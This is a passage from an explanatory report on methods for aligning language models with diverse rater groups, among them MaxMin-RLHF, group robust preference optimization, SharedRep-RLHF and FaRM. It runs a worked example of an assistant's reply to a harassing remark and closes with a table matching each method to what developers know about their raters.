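
Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to make a model's answers match the spread of opinion without knowing who the raters are. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite answer. Anyone whose favourite is answer i must prefer it to every rival, so the group can't be larger than

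u(i) = the lowest share of raters who prefer i, over all its rivals

The method then gives answer i the probability u(i) / (sum of all the u's).

In the earlier example with three replies, 64 percent of raters preferred the joke to each of the others, 36 percent preferred the objection to the joke, and nobody preferred the refusal to the objection. The upper limits are therefore 64, 36 and 0 percent. Because they add up to 100, here they are also the exact shares, so the assistant would joke 64 percent and object 36 percent of the time.

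The comparisons usually don't determine the shares. Suppose half of the raters rank the replies joke, objection, refusal, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison is a tie, and the objection is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them objection, joke, refusal, and the others reverse that order, every comparison is again a tie, but the joke is nobody's favourite. No method can distinguish these two populations from pairwise comparisons alone. Kim and colleagues' method gives each reply one third in both cases, so every group gets at least two-thirds of its proportional share.

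The team tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred standard RLHF's choices to a random film 78 percent of the time, but it never chose the favourite of at least one group. For the proportional method, the figure was 60 percent, but even the worst-represented group got 49 percent of its proportional share. A setting lets developers choose a compromise between the two methods.

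With a small language model, the benefit was less consistent. When groups differed in the style they liked, the worst-represented group got 50 percent of its share, compared with 38 percent under DPO. When they differed in the level of expertise they wanted, it got 14 percent, compared with 13 percent under DPO. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons, so these results are weak evidence about real people.

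The method solves a different problem from the one facing a developer worried about harassment. Like Xiao and colleagues' remedy for preference collapse, it keeps minority opinions in the model's answers regardless of who is asking. It also puts the members of M who prefer the objection in the same group as most of W. Giving W more influence still requires knowing who belongs to it.

### Collecting more ratings instead

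New ratings from the underrepresented group reduce the need for weights. The table shows how much each option adds to the original 1,000 ratings, if M and W should count equally.

| Ratings | Weight of each W rating | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 800 from M, 200 from W | 2.5 | 640 |
| 200 more in the usual mix | 2.5 | 768 |
| 200 more from W only | 1.5 | 1,067 |
| 600 more from W only | 1 | 1,600 |

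By Kish's formula, 200 extra ratings from W add 427 to the effective sample size, while 200 from the usual mix add 128. Recruiting from W is therefore worthwhile even if each rating costs three times as much. The new ratings should come from new members of W, including some who stopped using the product, if the developer can reach them.

A developer who can collect only a limited number of human ratings can collect more of them from groups whose ratings an AI predicts badly. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) does this and combines the human ratings with AI labels. In a test on sarcasm with 200 human ratings, this method gave the best result for Black raters, whose ratings the AI had predicted worst. Spreading the human ratings evenly did slightly better on average across ethnic groups.

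A cheaper option is to use a small number of real ratings to predict many more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes training a small classifier on 500 labels from PRISM participants in Africa aged 18 to 24, then using it to label about 27,000 pairs as that group might have. In most tests, models trained on these labels wrote answers closer to the group's own examples than models trained only on the group's real labels did, though with DPO their answers were slightly further away.

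Similar wording is weak evidence that the group would prefer an answer, and the classifier repeats any quirks in its 500 labels across the whole dataset. If those labels include few pairs about harassment, the classifier has little basis for predicting the group's preferences on them. A developer who tries this should keep some of the group's real ratings of harassment pairs out of training and check how often the classifier's predictions match them.

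## Training for the worst-served group

Reweighting requires the developer to choose each group's weight before training starts. A worst-group objective lets the training process set the weights, concentrating on whichever group the model currently serves worst. If V(g) measures how well the model serves group g, ordinary training raises a weighted average of V across groups, while a worst-group objective raises the smallest V(g). *MPO* (2025) points out that maximizing the smallest V(g) amounts to maximizing the weighted average under the weights that make it lowest.

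### MaxMin-RLHF step by step

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method of this kind. The method needs a rater ID for each preference pair, but no record of the raters' groups.

1. **Infer the groups.** The developer chooses a number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm puts each rater in the cluster whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
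2. **Fit a reward model to each cluster.** The algorithm retrains each reward model on the pairs from its own raters, then reassigns the raters. It repeats both steps until the clusters settle.
3. **Train the assistant.** The assistant writes answers, every reward model scores them, and the algorithm finds the cluster with the lowest average reward. It takes one ordinary reinforcement learning step to raise that cluster's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and then checks again which cluster is lowest.

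Suppose one reward model gives the joking reply A a 75 percent chance of beating the objecting reply B, and the other gives it 20 percent, matching groups M and W. A rater judged five such pairs and chose the objecting reply in four. These choices are about 28 times as likely under the second model as under the first, so the rater joins the second cluster.

The clusters follow raters' preferences and may not match any recorded group. If everyone judged just one pair, a cluster could contain all the raters who chose B, who make up 36 of every 100 raters, and only 16 of those 36 would belong to W. Clustering is fine if the developer wants to protect an opinion, but it guarantees nothing to people who have been harassed. A developer who has recorded the groups can skip the clustering.

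Training for the worst-served group also requires more than one judgement per rater. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that one comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under fairly mild conditions.

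The algorithm compares the groups' average rewards over all prompts, so a group can be badly served on harassment without having the lowest average. Suppose 2 percent of prompts concern harassment, and W's average reward on the rest is 0.1 points higher than M's. Even if the assistant always jokes about harassment, W's overall average stays above M's, so the algorithm treats M as the worst-served group and trains the assistant to joke. To prevent this, the developer has to compare the groups on harassment prompts separately.

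### Gains on simulated raters

Chakraborty's team first tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small, old language model. They used a sentiment classifier and a length rule to simulate raters, 80 percent of whom preferred positive reviews and 20 percent short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive reviews that were longer than the smaller group wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review can easily satisfy both of these groups, but it is not easy to write one reply that satisfies both users who want a joke and users who want an objection.

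In the larger test, the team used GPT-4 to simulate the raters and trained Tulu2-7B, an open model. Each of three datasets had two groups with different preferences. On one dataset, a single reward model ordered 70 percent of one group's pairs correctly when the groups were equal in size, but only 42 percent when that group was outnumbered ten to one, which is worse than guessing. The clustering put every simulated rater in the right group after four rounds.

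GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table averages the win rates over the three datasets.

| Training method | Win rate for the first group | Win rate for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward model, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

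The gain of 12 points over the last row probably overstates MaxMin's benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues describe training MaxMin's reward models on evenly split groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and the second group gained about 4 points over it. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Both groups did better on all three datasets, which is encouraging, but GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results.

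### When the worst-served group is small

A separate reward model for each group works badly when a group has few ratings. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served both groups similarly only once the minority reached about 20 percent. With fewer raters, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate to guide training well, however much weight it was given.

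Their remedy is to split each reward model into a shared part and a group's own part:

reward for group g = sum of (weight that g gives to feature k × amount of feature k in the answer)

The model learns the features from everyone's ratings, and only the weights are specific to a group. For harassment, the features might correspond to warmth, practical advice and whether the reply objects to the remark. A reward model trained only on W's ratings would have to learn to recognise an objection from those few pairs, whereas the shared model could also learn this from M's ratings, even though most of M dislike objections.

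The researchers tested this on film reviews and school maths problems, again with simulated groups. In the maths test, the larger group mostly wanted short solutions and the smaller group mostly wanted guiding questions. The scores measure how well the answers matched the smaller group's preferences. The last column is for a model trained on the groups' true rewards, which are available only in a simulation.

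| Task and size of the smaller group | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews, 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Maths, 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Maths, 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Maths, 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Maths, 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority group was very small. In maths, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority made up 15 percent or more, perhaps because the group then had enough ratings to train its own reward model. The results are a bit erratic, since MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5 percent minority than with a 1 percent one. Both simulated groups were also designed to want some brevity in the reviews and some correctness in the maths, which suits a method that relies on shared traits.

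Preference-Aware RLHF also keeps the groups' preferences apart while learning rewards. According to the ICLR 2026 workshop paper *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, its accuracy was 67.9 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for a single reward model, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. If overall accuracy is an average over the groups, the worst-served group must have gained at least 11 points, so the gap didn't narrow only because the best-served group did worse. But this was a controlled test without noise, and real raters often contradict themselves. If two equal groups always prefer opposite answers, any single reward model is right half of the time, so a method that separates the groups will almost certainly do better.

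### Rewards have no common zero

Worst-group training compares rewards across groups, but preference pairs give no basis for that comparison. Predicted choices depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding ten points to all of group W's rewards would not change any predicted choice. It could, however, stop W from ever counting as the worst-served group.

For groups M and W, the reward gaps between A and B are +1.10 and −1.39. Suppose the developer centres each group's rewards on zero. M then gives A a reward of 0.55 and B −0.55, while W gives A −0.69 and B 0.69. If the assistant jokes with probability q, the groups' expected rewards are

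V(M) = 0.55 × (2q − 1)

V(W) = −0.69 × (2q − 1)

V(W) is negative when q is above one half, and V(M) is negative when q is below one half. Both are zero when q equals one half, so the max-min solution gives A and B equally often.

Other zero points are just as consistent with the data, and they give different answers.

| What counts as zero for each group | How often the assistant jokes |
|---|---|
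| The midpoint between A and B | 50% |
| The reply the group likes less | 56% |
| The reply the group likes more | 44% |
| The starting model's average, if it jokes 90% of the time | 90% |
| The midpoint, with 1.24 points added to all of W's rewards | 100% |

For the fourth row, which measures each group's gain from training and may seem the most natural choice, the max-min solution is to leave the starting model and its bias unchanged. This is because any change to the mix of A and B makes one of the groups worse off than before.

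Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. They set a common zero by assuming that the reward formula has no constant term, so an answer whose features are all zero gets a reward of zero for every group. This makes the mathematics well defined, but it doesn't show that two groups with equal rewards are equally well served, because the features come from inside a language model and have no fixed relation to anyone's welfare.

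The scale of the rewards is also a problem because it depends on how consistently people choose. If members of W randomly chose the opposite of what they otherwise would 20 percent of the time, their recorded preference for A would rise from 20 to 32 percent, and the gap would shrink from −1.39 to −0.75. With each group's less-liked reply set to zero, the assistant would joke 41 percent of the time instead of 56, although nobody's opinion had changed.

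Nash welfare, a common compromise between the average and the minimum, doesn't remove the problem. It multiplies the groups' expected rewards, which must be positive, so the developer adds a constant to every reward. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, note that this constant cancels out of every comparison but can change which assistant comes out best. In the centred example, the best share of jokes is 41 percent if the developer adds 1 to both groups' rewards and 22 percent if the developer adds 3.

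A developer therefore has to choose the zero point and defend it. One option is to have each group compare the replies with the same reference, such as a refusal to discuss the matter, and score that reference as zero for everyone. This assumes that a refusal is equally bad for each group, which is debatable, but at least others can see the assumption and challenge it.

### Finding a compromise

If the assistant alternates between A and B, the woman in the example still has an even chance of getting a joke. Max-min training is more useful when a third reply suits both groups. Suppose both groups rate a warm reply that takes the remark seriously 0.3 points above the midpoint between A and B. Ignoring the penalty, the assistant would write this reply every time with the midpoint as zero, and 88 percent of the time with either of the next two zero points in the table. The choice of zero therefore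 matters much less when there is a good compromise.

Zhong and colleagues show that a pooled reward model can fail to identify a compromise reply. In their example, half of the population gives three answers rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons are all ties, so the model can't distinguish the middle answer from the other two. If the developer records who made each comparison and picks a single answer, the egalitarian (max-min) rule selects the middle one. This advantage disappears if the assistant may vary its replies, because alternating between the two extremes also gives each half 0.5 on average. Max-min training then clearly favours the compromise only if it gives both halves more than 0.5.

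The little evidence from real people is less encouraging. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) compared three rules for choosing a statement for a group, based on predictions of how much each member would agree with each candidate. The rules chose the statement with the highest average, highest minimum or highest product of the predicted scores. Members then rated the chosen statements. The choice of rule did not have the predicted effects on the groups' welfare, and all but one of the comparisons were consistent with chance. The candidates may have been too similar, or the predictions too rough, for the rule to matter.

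### Raising the weight of the group with the highest loss

Group robust preference optimization avoids the arbitrary zero by using each group's loss, which depends only on reward differences. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply it to DPO. (They shorten the name to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimization.) The goal is to minimize the highest DPO loss of any group. After each batch, the algorithm updates the weights:

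new weight of g = old weight of g × exp(step size × loss of g), rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1

The next model update multiplies the loss on each group's pairs by that group's weight. Suppose M and W start with equal weights, their losses are 0.6 and 0.9, and the step size is 1. W's weight rises to 57 percent after one update. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 95 percent after ten updates. In practice, W's loss falls as its weight rises, and the weights settle. The full algorithm also corrects for group size, so that a small group doesn't lose influence because its pairs come up less often.

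Ramesh's team included the group in the prompt, so the trained model can answer each group differently. If the developer leaves the group out, the model has to make the same prediction for M and W. Their losses are equal when the model gives A a 50 percent chance of beating B, and any other prediction raises the loss of one group. With that prediction, DPO doesn't change how often the starting model jokes.

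The method has its own bias because it counts unavoidable loss. If W's members are split evenly over a pair, no model can bring their loss below 0.69. Suppose 75 percent of M prefer one of the answers. Moving the prediction for that answer from 50 to 60 percent would cut M's loss by 0.08 and raise W's by 0.02, but a worst-group objective rules this out. A group with many careless raters also has a high loss that training can't remove, and it may get the largest weight because of that. It is safer to compare how much each group's loss exceeds that of a model trained on that group alone. For M and W, this moves the shared prediction for A from 50 to 47 percent.

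The team tested the robust method on real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, a country's most popular answer was the winner and a random other answer was the loser. The team trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, using IPO, a variant of DPO that is less prone to extreme probabilities. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary version.

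The two countries that gained weight were apparently Egypt and Japan, if the team numbered the countries in the order it listed them. Japan had the most data of the five, so correcting for group size would have reduced its influence. A group can be badly served without being outnumbered. In tests on synthetic data where the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, correcting only for group size had no effect, but the robust method still helped.

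This test uses real people's opinions, so it is more convincing than tests with simulated raters. But taking each country's most popular answer discards disagreement within the country, and choosing a survey answer is quite different from judging a reply to harassment. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that the objective can be too cautious and lower the average result. They offer a setting that balances the worst group's loss against the average.

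Some philosophers and economists would reject the goal of maximizing the worst-served group's utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes that individuals and society both choose rationally under uncertainty, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must maximize the sum of everyone's utility. Max-min conflicts with this because it accepts any loss to a better-served group for the smallest gain to the worst-served one. The theorem doesn't solve the measurement problem, since adding utilities still requires a common scale, but it gives developers a good reason to check how much the other groups lose.

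### Giving each group its own answers

If M and W want opposite replies, the assistant can satisfy both only by answering them differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method for doing this when the groups are known and may overlap. The method keeps a mix of answers for each group, combines the mixes of the groups that a user belongs to, and updates them after each comparison. It aims to give each group's members answers that are at least nearly as popular within the group as any fixed mix would be.

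Popularity within a group is a win rate, so this part of the method needs no common zero. The same idea works when everyone must get the same answers. If the assistant jokes with probability q, members of W would prefer, by a margin of 0.6 × q, an assistant that always objects, and members of M would prefer, by a margin of 0.5 × (1 − q), one that always jokes. The larger of these two margins is smallest when the assistant jokes 45 percent of the time, wherever the developer puts the zero.

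The researchers tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They measured distortion, the average satisfaction a group would get from its best fixed mix divided by what it actually gets. The worst-served group's distortion was 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under a method that gives everyone the same mix. The group therefore got about 93 percent of the satisfaction its best fixed mix would provide, instead of 78 percent.

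Coffee is an easy case because one person's choice of coffee doesn't harm anyone else. For harassment, the assistant would have to know whether a user belongs to W, which could mean storing whether she has been harassed. It would also joke with the quarter of M who would rather it objected, and with anyone who hasn't disclosed their group. A group that enjoys harassing jokes would get more of them.

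### Penalizing unequal rewards

Li and colleagues take another approach with FaRM, the repair method that accompanied their audit of nine reward models. It starts from a finished reward model and pairs of answers that a language model wrote as members of different groups. FaRM then adjusts the reward model to minimize

(1 − λ) × (reward of one answer − reward of the other)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

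Setting λ to 1 leaves the reward model unchanged. When λ is 0, the best solution is to give every answer the same reward, which achieves perfect equality but is useless for training.

The team tried FaRM on two reward models. Average disparity is the agreement disparity averaged over the audit's nine attributes. The other rows are scores on benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better answer.

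| | Llama-based model, before | After | Gemma-based model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average disparity (points) | 5.5 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Chat | 91.6 | 81.8 | 94.4 | 88.8 |
| Harder chat | 84.9 | 73.9 | 40.8 | 37.8 |
| Safety | 92.7 | 87.5 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
| Reasoning | 94.5 | 86.1 | 76.4 | 71.1 |

The Llama-based model's errors on chat more than doubled, from 8.4 to 18.2 percent, and its errors on safety rose from 7.3 to 12.5 percent, though Li's team calls the loss of accuracy a slight compromise. The lower accuracy may explain some of the fall in disparity, since disparity tends to shrink as a reward model gets closer to scoring at random. It doesn't explain all of the fall, because the team reports that agreement rose for some badly served groups. The team also tried several values of λ and reported the one that did best on the test data, which tends to make results look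 better than they are.

Equal reward is a reasonable aim when two answers express different opinions and neither is better, as with some of the team's questions about whether to legalize internet gambling, but not when one answer is worse. If the language model laughs off the colleague's remark when writing as a member of M, and objects to it when writing as a member of W, FaRM trains the reward model to treat the two replies as equally good. It would do the same if one answer contained a factual mistake. Before using FaRM, a developer needs people to check that the paired answers are equally good and that the groups recognise them as their own.

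Other fairness methods allow one answer to score higher than another. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* checks whether the reward model ranks each pair of answers as the human did, and limits how much this agreement rate may differ between groups during training. This suits the harassing remark better because the reward model can still learn that one reply is worse. But a single ranking can't fully satisfy both M and W, since their majorities disagree.

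Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, apply a fairness term to the gap in reward between the winning and losing answers, so that gaps of 2 and 2 count as fairer than gaps of 1 and 3. Their reward models scored about as well on benchmarks as an ordinary one, but the test compared types of data, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not groups of people. The method also takes the labels as correct, so if the joke won the majority vote, a fairer gap still favours it.

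### Choosing by what the developer knows

No published test of these methods used real people's judgements of replies to harassment, so a developer should treat the options below as candidates for a pilot. Whichever one they choose, they should compare it with simple fixed weights.

| What the developer knows about the raters | Method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous judgement per rater | None yet. Collect more judgements from each rater, and record groups if possible | Indifference and strong disagreement look the same |
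| Several judgements per rater, but no groups | MaxMin-RLHF with inferred clusters | The clusters may not match the people the developer wants to protect |
| Groups on record, each with plenty of ratings | Group robust preference optimization, or MaxMin-RLHF without the clustering | Divided or careless groups get too much weight under the first, and the zero point decides the result under the second |
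| Groups on record, but the worst-served one is small | SharedRep-RLHF, along with more ratings from that group | The groups may share fewer traits than the method assumes |
| Groups on record for raters and for users | Separate answers for each group | The assistant needs sensitive information, and may give a group harmful answers that it likes |
| No raters from some groups, only answers written in their name | FaRM, and only where people have checked that the answers are equally good | The reward model learns to ignore real differences in quality |
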